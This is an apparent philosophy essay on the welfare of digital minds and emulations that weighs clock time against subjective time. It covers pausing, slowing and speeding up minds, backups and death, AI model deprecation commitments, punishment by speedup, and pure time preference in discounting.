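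Caviola and Saad also asked what share of digital welfare would come from super-beneficiaries, defined as digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. A humanlike mind at *s* = 2000 would qualify if its welfare per clock year is measured by subjective time, but would have only a typical human's capacity if it is measured by clock time. The low answers aren't evidence for the clock-time view, though, because participants also doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or would have a commercial reason to.

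*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses both clocks without comparing them. It counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. Its first method estimates demand for each use, such as virtual friends or AI employees, and adds up the results, giving a median total of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and about 1.3 billion in 2050. This method counts individuals, so a fast mind and a slow one each count as one.

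Shiller then weights these numbers by how many clock hours a year each kind of system is active and by how many of the traits it has. He assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, or 312 hours a year, partly because it has no obvious reason to spend much more subjective time in a conversation than the person it is talking to. If the friend ran at *s* = 1000, it would experience almost 36 subjective years in those hours, but its weight would not change.

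Speed matters less for virtual friends than for AI researchers and employees, which need not keep pace with a human. Hanson's reasons for speed also apply best to researchers and employees. Friends and other social systems make up most of Shiller's median estimate, but researchers and employees matter much more in his average estimate, which gives more influence to unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers. So if subjective time is the right measure, weighting by clock hours could understate welfare most in the scenarios that contribute most to the average.

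His second method estimates how much of the world's computing will go to digital minds and divides it by the amount needed for one "subjective second" of a digital mind's life. In his example, digital minds get 2 × 10^22 operations per second in 2050 and each subjective second takes 10^18 operations, so he counts 20,000 minds. But the division gives 20,000 subjective seconds per clock second, which could belong to 20,000 minds at *s* = 1 or to 20 minds at *s* = 1000.

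The result depends heavily on how much computation a subjective second requires. Shiller uses 10^15 operations for a human brain. For a small language model, he uses about 1.4 × 10^12, the number needed to process 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one of his middle scenarios, the computing available for digital minds in 2045 would support about 3 million minds at the human-brain figure and 2.2 billion at the language-model figure. Because he counts 100 tokens as one subjective second, a copy that processed 1,000 tokens per clock second would have *s* = 10. Unlike an emulation, a language model has no original brain to measure its speed against, so its *s* depends on Shiller's convention.

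Simply adding up welfare in subjective time requires only the number of subjective seconds, which Shiller's second method gives. Measuring welfare in clock time also requires knowing how fast the minds run. If the 2.2 billion minds were really 2.2 million running at *s* = 1000, their welfare on this measure would be a thousandth as large. Anyone who uses a critical level, or gives priority to the worse off, would also need to know how long each mind lasts before its owner deletes it.

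## Whether pausing, slowing or speeding up a running mind harms it

An engineer who controls the computer running an emulation can do things to it that nobody can do to a person. She can pause it, with or without knowing that it will be restarted, or stop it for good and keep a file of its last state. She can also slow it down, or speed it up without asking. Ordinary ideas about injury and death don't fit these acts well, and how bad some of them are depends on whether we measure by clock time or subjective time.

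### A pause that is certain to end

Suppose the engineer pauses the copy in the sun and its virtual garden while the copy is in the middle of a thought, then restarts both ten years later. The copy finishes the thought without noticing the pause, so one can argue that it has lost nothing.

1. During the pause the copy has no experiences, good or bad.
2. After the restart it has exactly the experiences it would have had anyway.
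3. So its life contains as much welfare as it would have without the pause.

This holds for both clocks, since a stretch without experience adds nothing to either sum. But it assumes that the pause doesn't reduce the copy's total running time. If the owner has paid for the hardware only until a fixed date, the copy loses ten clock years of running to a ten-year pause, or 10,000 subjective years at *s* = 1000.

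Dreamless sleep resembles a pause, but a sleeper's brain stays active, and she ages and needs the rest. General anaesthesia is closer, because patients often report that no time seemed to pass. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, imagines a closer case, in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10°C and stop his heart and blood flow for an hour to repair an aneurysm. Surgeons already do something similar, usually at higher temperatures, in some operations on the aorta, and the brain's electrical activity can stop during the procedure. Few people would say that the operation replaces the patient with someone new. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare becoming an emulation to waking from a coma, and hold that moving from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in survival.

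*Substrate Independence 101*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, instead treats static storage between two computers as equivalent to brain death, because the mind's parts stop acting on one another. If that is right, every pause kills the mind. But the stored file is itself a causal link, because it determines the mind's first state after the restart. An ordinary processor is also nearly static between ticks of its clock, so anyone who accepts this view has to explain why a running emulation doesn't die billions of times a second.

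### What a paused mind misses

The argument that nothing is lost is much weaker for a mind with ties outside its garden. If an emulation pauses for ten years when its daughter is eight, she will be 18 when it next sees her. It will feel nothing during those years, but its later experiences will differ from those it would have had.

How much a paused mind misses of its friends' lives depends on how fast they run. A one-day pause hardly matters to an emulation with human friends, but if its friends run at *s* = 1000, they live through 2.7 years without it. If its friends pause with it, it misses none of their lives.

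Pausing a mind can also frustrate projects and desires tied to a date. If an emulation wanted to watch an eclipse but was paused that day, its desire went unfulfilled even though it never felt the loss. If it had promised to give a lecture in July and an engineer paused it from March to August, it broke its promise through no fault of its own.

A pause can also help. A fast researcher could skip the eleven subjective months it would otherwise spend waiting for an overnight cell culture. But the pause is a service only if the mind asks for it. Bostrom and Shulman say that moving a mind between computers need not be objectionable if the mind consents. Pausing a mind without its consent seems wrong for the same reason that it would be wrong to drug a stranger and keep her asleep for a week, even if she were returned in perfect health.

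An employer could use harmless-looking pauses to leave a mind with nothing but work. Suppose the employer runs an emulation for an eight-hour shift each day and pauses it for the other sixteen hours. For the emulation, each shift begins the moment the last one ends, so it never has time off. It doesn't suffer during the pauses, but it is harmed because the employer runs it only during working hours.

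### A pause that may never end

If nobody can guarantee a restart, a pause gambles with the rest of the mind's life. Let *V* be the welfare that the rest of its life would have contained, and *r* the chance of a restart. The expected loss is

(1 − *r*)·*V*.

Suppose an emulation at *s* = 1 has 40 years ahead of it at a welfare level of 1, and its file has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in each year of storage. After 50 years *r* is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the expected loss from the pause is about 16 of its 40 units. At *s* = 1000, the same 40 clock years contain 40,000 units if welfare is counted by subjective time and 40 if it is counted by clock time. The pause puts the same fraction at risk on both counts, but the expected loss is a thousand times larger on the subjective one. This matters if an operator short of hardware has to decide which minds to pause.

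A mind that does wake up has lost no years, but the engineer still risked its life. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, where a villain deletes someone's only backup. The villain has wronged her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup and never learns it was deleted. A mind that knows about the risk beforehand may also dread it, which is a harm it would feel.

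### When a stored mind counts as dead

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveys the moral problems of building and using emulations. These include when it would be right to "kill" or "revive" one, according to the publisher's release, *Can software suffer?* (2014). In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is always "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity". An emulation whose file sits forgotten on a disk is dead if "irreversible" means that nobody will ever restart it, but not if it means that nobody can. The distinction hardly matters for humans.

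On the deprivation account, usually associated with Thomas Nagel, death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. Whether a permanent pause counts as death then matters less, because a stored mind that never runs again loses exactly as much as a deleted one. Stopping a mind indefinitely with its state saved is as bad as death if there is no chance of revival, and less bad as the chance rises. On this account, stopping a mind that had only misery ahead of it does not harm it.

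Shulman and Bostrom apply this idea to digital minds that companies erase and replace soon after creating them. Such minds could be psychologically mature and able to run for a very long time, so ending them early might deprive them of a lot, or be unfair when others live long lives. But an emulation that runs at *s* = 1000 for 30 clock days lives 82 subjective years, about a full human life. Even then, another clock month at that speed would give it 82 more years.

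A mind restored from an old backup loses only its memories since that backup, which Sandberg calls a partial death. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Shriya, a humanlike AI who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup, feeling as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. He argues that death would then come in degrees, because restoring her from a ten-year-old backup would lose much more of her, and restoring her from one made when she was five would lose nearly everything.

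The age of the backup should be measured in subjective time. If Shriya ran at *s* = 1000, five months would cover more than 400 years of her life, and the restored AI might share little with the one that fell. She would need a new backup about every nine hours of clock time to lose no more than a human-speed mind would with annual backups. Measuring backups this way is compatible with the clock-time view, which concerns pleasure and pain, not how quickly a mind changes.

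Bostrom and Shulman think developers should store enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to rebuild them later. They observe that current training would be extremely unethical if done to humans, partly because it involves "frequent killing and replacement". Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running instance when they end it. If that costs too much, they could keep what they need to reconstruct it, such as the model, its training data and the users' keystrokes. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this may be reasonable. Storing this information would also let people compensate AI systems later for restrictions that safety requires now.

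### Promises to retired AI models

The AI company Anthropic has made public commitments of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of all its publicly released models, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but not to act on them. It gave several reasons, including safety and research, and called possible harm to the models themselves the most speculative of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI labs.

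Anthropic went further for one model in 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a newsletter after the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models. Its *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired in June and Claude Opus 4.1 as retired in August. In the same document, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

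If these models had welfare, most of the retired ones would be in something like a pause that might never end. But weights don't record what a particular conversation was like for the model that had it. If each running instance is a separate mind, keeping the weights preserves only what the instances had in common, not the end state that Bostrom and Shulman want developers to save.

### A mind frozen in pain

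Suppose an emulation has a severe toothache when an engineer halts its processor. The computer's memory holds the emulation's whole state for a year, and then the engineer restarts the processor. Does the toothache continue during that year?

On the subjective-time view, pausing an emulation with toothache for a year does not harm it, because a year at zero speed contains no subjective time. This case is harder for the clock-time view. If a pain is a state, as being hot is a state of a kettle, and the paused emulation is still in that state, then it has a year of toothache. Pausing a mind in pain would then be one of the cruellest things anyone could do to it, and a paused happy mind would go on accumulating pleasure while its file sat in storage.

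The natural reply is that experience requires a process. In a halted emulation, no simulated neurons fire and nothing responds to anything, so the stored file of a mind in pain feels no pain, just as a recording on a shelf makes no sound. I find this convincing. If it is right, then on both views it is kind to pause a patient in agony until a treatment is ready.

However, the reply creates a problem for the clock-time theorist. Mogensen doesn't discuss frozen minds, but he answers the computational argument by saying that the time a machine spends in each configuration may matter to experience. A pause is a very long stay in one configuration. If time spent in a configuration counts towards a pain, he needs to explain why it stops counting when the engineer halts the machine. He also suggests that consciousness may hold each content until the next refresh, which raises the same problem because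 a halted emulation hasn't reached its next refresh.

He could say that holding a content takes activity, as a screen needs its backlight, but that activity must be the mind's own processing. A computer's working memory loses its contents unless the hardware rewrites them many times a second, while a solid-state drive keeps them with the power off. If the rewriting were enough, the toothache would go on in working memory and stop when the engineer copied the file to a drive, which would be strange.

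A clock-time theorist can accept that pain requires processing and still measure how long it lasts by the clock. A fire needs fuel, but how long it burns is a separate question from how much fuel it uses. This is a good answer to the charge that she has given up her view. She still faces a hard case when the processing neither runs normally nor stops.

Suppose the engineer advances the emulation by one simulated millisecond every hour, and the hardware computes each step in a microsecond. In a year the emulation runs 8,766 steps, or about 8.8 seconds of subjective time. By the clock, the toothache lasts 8.8 *milliseconds* if the waits count as pauses, and a year if the emulation is just running slowly. The clock-time theorist has to choose between these descriptions, and she can't do so using only the rule that experience requires a process.

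### Slow retirement

Slowing a mind can take away most of its future or none of it, depending on what determines when its life ends. Suppose an emulation running at *s* = 1 has 40 years ahead of it at a welfare level of 1, and its owner slows it to *s* = 0.1. Because the welfare level is 1, the years in the table are also the welfare totals.

| What happens | Clock years left | Subjective years left |
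|---|---|---|
| The owner doesn't slow it | 40 | 40 |
| The owner slows it and runs it until it has lived as much as planned | 400 | 40 |
| The owner slows it, and the hardware stops on the original date | 40 | 4 |

On the subjective-time view, slowing the emulation cuts its welfare per clock hour to a tenth whether its end date is fixed or its owner lets it finish, but reduces its total welfare only if the end date is fixed. On the clock-time view, slowing never reduces its total welfare, and adds 360 units if its owner lets it finish.

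Robin Hanson expects many of the emulations in his imagined society to retire to slow speeds, because a slow mind costs much less per year. If running costs are proportional to speed, slowing down doesn't buy more subjective time with a fixed sum of money, but it does if the money earns interest. Suppose a retiree's savings would pay for ten years at *s* = 1 and earn 5 per cent a year. At full speed the money runs out after about 14 years. At *s* = 0.5 the interest covers the whole cost, so the retiree could go on indefinitely, and after 28 clock years it would have had as much subjective time as it could have had at full speed.

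It is optimistic to expect a slowed mind to run indefinitely, because someone has to keep the machine running. Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and expropriations could happen as often as they have historically, but measured in the subjective time of digital minds. If a society running at *s* = 1000 had one such upheaval every 50 subjective years, one would happen every 18 clock days, and a human would have to survive about 1,600 of them in 80 years. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace. A retiree running at *s* = 0.01 would face a hundred times as many upheavals in 80 subjective years.

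A slowed mind would also lose touch with everyone running faster than itself. At *s* = 0.01, it would experience only 66 days while a grandchild grew from birth to 18. An employer could also misuse the clock-time view. If a worker is as well off each year at *s* = 0.01 as at full speed (the slow-running objection), the employer could claim to have paid for five good years of retirement after giving the worker 18 days of experience.

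### A thousand-year sentence in a working day

In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache imagines punishing a convicted criminal by uploading them and running the upload, against its will, a million times faster than normal, so that it could serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. She later clarified that she does not advocate this, and she doubts that anyone will ever be sure enough that an upload is the same person as the criminal to use it as a punishment.

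Her figure of eight and a half hours, which she takes from Bostrom, is slightly too low. A thousand years is about 8.77 million hours, which at *s* = 1,000,000 takes 8 hours and 46 minutes. In eight and a half hours the prisoner would serve about 970 years, and the missing 30 years are as long as the minimum terms in the murder case that prompted her post.

By the clock, the prisoner has spent a working day in a cell. A clock-time theorist can still point to losses that don't depend on how long any unpleasant feeling lasted. After a thousand subjective years, the person who comes out in the evening may remember almost nothing of the one who went in that morning. But if prison life is mildly unpleasant throughout, the theorist has to say that the total unpleasantness is no greater than an ordinary prisoner's after one day. Most people will find that very hard to accept, which is some evidence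 for the subjective-time view. However, they may be picturing a thousand years of human imprisonment, and whether the prisoner's day is comparable to that is the point in dispute.

Readers of the post assumed that the long sentence would be severe. One objected that making the extra years bad enough to count as punishment would be psychological torture. Another pointed out that a country could still use whips and shackles, and that one which has given them up has already decided not to match the victim's suffering. Both objections seem right on the subjective-time view, but on the clock-time view it is hard to see why a day of mild unpleasantness would be torture.

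Prison sentences fixed in calendar time would punish emulations very unequally, even if no one meant to be cruel. In a ten-year sentence, an emulation that already ran at *s* = 1000 would serve 10,000 subjective years, and one that ran at *s* = 0.01 would serve about 37 subjective days.

A paused mind stops ageing while everyone else continues, and speeding a mind up has the opposite effect. Suppose an employer runs an emulation at *s* = 1000 for eight hours overnight to finish a project. Its friends notice nothing, but it has worked for 333 subjective days without them. If its owner will pay for only 80 subjective years, the employer has also used up most of a year of its life. On the subjective-time view, an emulation that agreed to "a night's work" did not consent to this unless it knew how fast it would be running.

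## Whose clock a discount rate should follow

People often give a benefit less weight the further off it is, and economists do the same when they compare costs and benefits at different dates. For humans, clock time and subjective time are about the same, so nobody has to ask which one to discount by. An emulation at *s* = 1000 that expects a reward in one year of clock time will wait a thousand subjective years for it, so its discount depends on which measure is used.

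Economists discount future money for several reasons, and pure time preference is only one of them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the standard formula for the real interest rate,

r = ρ + σ*g*,

where ρ is time discounting, *g* is economic growth, and σ measures how much people care about keeping their consumption steady. The growth term appears because people who will be richer later gain less from an extra dollar then. The chance of dying first raises ρ, and so does any plain preference for having good things sooner. That preference is pure time preference, usually written δ. To isolate it, imagine a benefit that is certain to arrive, is equally large whenever it arrives, and goes to someone who is equally well off either way. Anyone who still gives it less weight because it comes later has a positive δ.

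Interest gives no reason to discount welfare itself because, as Cowen (2007) points out in *Caring about the Distant Future*, well-being can't be invested for a return the way a dollar can. He also separates a person's impatience about her own life from a society's discounting of other people's. Someone may want her steak tonight rather than tomorrow, and Cowen leaves open whether that is rational. But her unborn great-great-grandchildren are not "sitting around, waiting impatiently", so her impatience can't justify counting their lives for less.

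### Three per cent of which year

Suppose δ is 3 per cent a year. A rate of δ per subjective year equals a rate of

*s*·δ per clock year,

which at *s* = 1000 is 30, or 3,000 per cent. A benefit one clock year away then keeps e^(−30) of its weight, about a ten-trillionth. If the rate follows the clock instead, the same benefit keeps 97 per cent, and the mind's next subjective year loses only 0.003 per cent. A benefit loses half its weight after 23 clock years on the second method and after about eight days on the first.

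Someone who measures welfare in subjective time does not have to discount in subjective time too. The table gives the discounted total for a life of 80 clock years at a welfare level of 1 and a discount rate δ of 3 per cent.

| Life | Discounting by the clock | Discounting by subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 30 |
| Mind at *s* = 1000, welfare in clock time | 30 | 0.03 |
| Mind at *s* = 1000, welfare in subjective time | 30,300 | 33 |

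A subjective-time theorist who also discounts by subjective time therefore gives speed little extra value, rating 80,000 subjective years of life only 10 per cent above a human's 80, because nearly all of those years come so late that they are discounted to almost nothing.

A mind that ran about 36,500 times faster than a human would experience a century every day. Participants in an online discussion of very fast minds disagreed about whether it would care as little about tomorrow as people care about the next century. One thought its patience would depend on how long it expected to live and how far ahead it could predict. This seems right, if incomplete. People ignore the next century partly because they will be dead for most of it, whereas the fast mind expects to see tomorrow. Others suggested that a mind with a vast subjective lifespan would have time to wait, or could switch itself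 off until something happened.

But a copied brain would also inherit human impatience. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites experiments in which people imagined future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones, and others in which they thought of their future selves much as they think of strangers. If a mind's connection to its future self fades with the years it experiences, this kind of impatience would follow subjective time. This predicts how the copy would choose but doesn't justify the choice. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed people's impatience on a defective "telescopic faculty". A fast mind would have the same defect, and tomorrow would be further away in its subjective time.

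### Two clocks and one charity

Minds of different speeds may have to make decisions together. Suppose a human and the copy run a charity for human patients. The charity can pay for either operations that will cure 100 people in a month or a clinic that will cure 200 people in a year. Both trustees discount other people's welfare at 3 per cent for each year of their own time. To the human, the operations are worth 99.8 immediate cures and the clinic 194. To the copy, the operations are worth 8.2 and the clinic practically nothing, so the clinic would have to cure about 88 trillion people before the copy preferred it.

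They could average their weights. The clinic would then win by 97 to 54, because the copy's weight for anything a year away is so small that the average is half the human's. Cowen describes a similar effect among people who disagree about discount rates, where the lowest rate gains influence the further ahead they look. Among minds of different speeds, the slowest would end up deciding about the distant future.

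The copy's ranking also changes with its speed. If it plans to slow to *s* = 1 today, it agrees with the human. If it plans to run at full speed until the operations are over and then pause for eleven months, the clinic is worth 16 and again ranks above the operations. A copy that knows its future speeds can allow for them from the start, so it need not contradict its own plans. Still, a trustee's pause seems irrelevant to whether building a clinic for somebody else is the better choice.

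Changing speed makes more sense for a mind's own rewards. In *The theory of interstellar trade* (Marginal Revolution, 2008), Cowen remarks that people could lower their time preference by buying fuel for very fast space travel, since hardly any time would pass for them before the reward arrived. An emulation could get the same effect by pausing, paying for storage instead of fuel.

### Astronauts in the distant future

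Cowen uses relativity as an argument against discounting welfare at all. He imagines a crew who travel at close to the speed of light and come home, hardly aged, millions of years later. If later welfare counts for less, the people who equip the ship have almost no reason to give the crew enough fuel for a safe landing. (Cowen says that the crew would find other people's clocks speeding up. In steady flight they would measure those clocks as running slow, but he is right that they would age less over the round trip.)

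A shorter journey shows why switching to the crew's clock does not help. Suppose the crew age 5 years while 500 pass on the ground. Cowen calculates that, at 5 per cent a year, an outcome today counts 39 billion times as much as the same outcome in 500 years. Discounting by the crew's own 5 years instead preserves about 78 per cent of the value of their lives. But suppose a farmer lives beside the landing site. Planners who discount her life by 500 years and the crew's by 5 would value each astronaut about 30 billion times as much as her, although all of them would die on the same afternoon.

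The crew resemble an emulation at *s* = 0.01, which also lives through 5 years while 500 pass, so a society with slow minds would face the same problem even without space travel. Discounting everybody by a single shared calendar would treat the farmer and the crew alike, but it would leave the crew without fuel. Cowen would give distance in time no more weight than distance in space.

### The case for a rate of zero

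Most philosophers who have written about pure time preference for other people's welfare reject it. Lloyd, who does not, lists Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among its opponents, and quotes Frank Ramsey, who called it "ethically indefensible" and traced it to weak imagination. Simon Caney argues that a person's date of birth, like her race or gender, is no reason to count her interests for less. Cowen and Parfit ask readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert.

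Discounting future deaths has more extreme implications when the rate follows a fast mind's clock. At 5 per cent a year, one death now counts for as much as 131 deaths a century later. If the rate follows the subjective time of a planner at *s* = 1000, that century passes in about five weeks of calendar time, so the planner should let 131 people die five weeks from now to save one today.

A discount rate of zero also avoids the question of whose clock to use, because *s* × 0 is 0 for every mind. This is convenient, but it does not prove that the rate should be zero, since people who discount could avoid the same conflicts by agreeing on one calendar. They would then have to explain why that calendar has moral authority over minds that live by another.

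### Which clock the defences imply

Lloyd defends the idea that people have stronger duties to those nearer in time. In his main example, someone trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the first. He also cites a survey by Shane Frederick in which the median respondent thought that saving 324 lives in a century was as good as saving 100 this year, a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. In the same survey, though, 64 per cent said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that these respondents were judging how bad the deaths were, and that people can have a stronger duty to prevent one of two equally bad things.

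Lloyd explains why nearness matters by considering which events a person can still affect, given the limit set by the speed of light. The person in the bunker and the people threatened in five days can affect nearly all the same events, including many that will be over before anyone in the second town faces its missile. Lloyd thinks sharing responsibility for these events strengthens the duty to help, somewhat as friendship does.

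On this account the discount should follow physical time. A fast thinker's signals travel no faster than anyone else's, so running at *s* = 1000 doesn't change how much of the future two minds can both affect. Under it, both of the charity's trustees should therefore use the same rate. It is less clear why sharing a set of possible events should resemble friendship, especially between strangers who will never cooperate on any of them.

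Lloyd also rejects a constant rate, because at some distance it would make one life today outweigh a billion lives later. At 3 per cent a year by the clock, this happens after 691 years. If the rate follows the subjective time of a mind at *s* = 1000, it happens after about eight months of clock time. He concludes that the weight of future lives must level off above zero. This would also limit disagreement between minds that use different clocks. If the weight never fell below a half, two minds could disagree about the importance of a future life by at most a factor of two, compared with trillions for the charity's trustees. The drawback is that people may plan to prevent a large distant harm, then find that their duty has switched to a smaller, earlier one as it approaches.

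Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, explores a defence of positive δ based on partiality towards kin. People may favour their children over strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour its near descendants over remote ones. The working-paper version, *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, discusses an objection from Parfit that such partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. Mogensen thinks the defence works best for decisions that the whole world makes together, such as those on climate change.

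Kinship weakens with each generation, so a discount based on it should count generations rather than clock or subjective years. If fast emulations raised children every 30 subjective years, 33 generations would pass in one clock year, and the discount would be close to a discount on subjective time. But if they lived for thousands of years and had no children, there might be nothing to discount. Copying makes generations harder to count, because an exact copy seems a closer relative than a child.

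A third defence, which Lloyd attributes to Avner de-Shalit, gives more weight to people in the chooser's own moral community. Communities change as their members argue and lose touch with old customs. In a society of fast minds, this discount would therefore roughly follow the society's subjective time, however fast the chooser thinks.

### Interest and the shared calendar

Interest follows a shared clock whatever people prefer. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking article written in 1978, Krugman (2010) asks how a merchant should calculate interest on cargo in a ship that travels at close to the speed of light. Suppose she buys cargo for 100, carries it on a voyage that takes 20 years by the planets' clocks and 10 by the ship's, and sells it for 200. At 5 per cent interest over the ship's 10 years, she needed 163 to break even, so she seems to have made a profit. But if she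 had bought a bond for 100 at home instead, it would now be worth 265. Krugman concludes that interest on the cargo should follow the planets' clocks, because the bond's value doesn't depend on how long the merchant feels she has been away.

A fast mind's savings earn interest in clock time, so at *s* = 1000, a rate of 5 per cent a clock year is 0.005 per cent a subjective year. If the mind discounts the future at 3 per cent a subjective year, it would rather borrow than save at any interest rate below 3,000 per cent a clock year. A human who discounts at 3 per cent a clock year would lend to it at 10 per cent. Fast minds might therefore end up deeply in debt to slow ones, although they could also earn a great deal before the first payment fell due.

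Robin Hanson's growth estimates have a similar effect on fast emulations. On The Jim Rutt Show, he guessed that an economy of emulations would double every month or so, and that a typical emulation would run at about *s* = 1000 and live through roughly a century in that time. A month at that speed is 83 subjective years, so the economy would grow by about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, compared with nearly 5 per cent a year for an economy that doubles every 15 years. In Hanson (2012), *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the fastest emulations experience a weekly doubling as taking a millennium or more. If σ is 1, growth would add over 800 per cent to the yearly interest rate on a human's calendar and less than 1 per cent to the rate per subjective year of a typical emulation. Humans with savings would get rich very quickly, while the economy would seem nearly stagnant to the emulations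 around them.

Cowen suggests that in a world with fast spaceships, the cost of the fuel needed to carry a saver into the future would cap interest rates. If pausing is cheap and safe, emulations that want to be rich could buy bonds and switch themselves off, and the extra saving would push interest rates down.

### Risk on the clock

A data centre is equally likely to catch fire in a given hour however fast the minds inside it think. Suppose a computer has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each clock year, and its emulations have no backup elsewhere. They can expect to last 100 clock years, which is 100 subjective years at *s* = 1 and 100,000 at *s* = 1000. An emulation at *s* = 1000 has a 99.999 per cent chance of surviving its next subjective year. Even with no pure time preference, it should discount welfare in the next subjective year by 0.001 per cent and welfare in the next clock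 year by 1 per cent.

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate on welfare as an allowance for possible events that a forecast leaves out. Cowen prefers to count risks directly, because risk doesn't always increase with distance in time. His advice is safer for fast minds, since some dangers speed up when thought does.

Political upheaval is one of them, and it threatens a slow investor's savings as well as a slow retiree's life. A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* explained that if emulations live through 500 years in a month, an investor who waits two weeks is trusting their institutions for about as long as the United States has existed. In an interview with MIT, Hanson guessed that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two. In that time a typical worker would live through up to 2,000 subjective years, while a retiree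 at human speed would live through two at most.

Other dangers come from the mind itself, such as a slow build-up of errors or a decision to stop. Let *h* be the risk per clock year from outside and *k* the risk per subjective year from within. The total risk per clock year is *h* + *s*·*k*, so the expected subjective life is

*s*/(*h* + *s*·*k*).

With *h* at 1 per cent and *k* at 0.01 per cent, a mind at *s* = 1000 can expect to live about 9 clock years, or 9,100 subjective years, rather than the 100,000 that the outside risk alone would allow. Running even faster adds little, because the expected subjective life cannot exceed 1/*k*, or 10,000 years.
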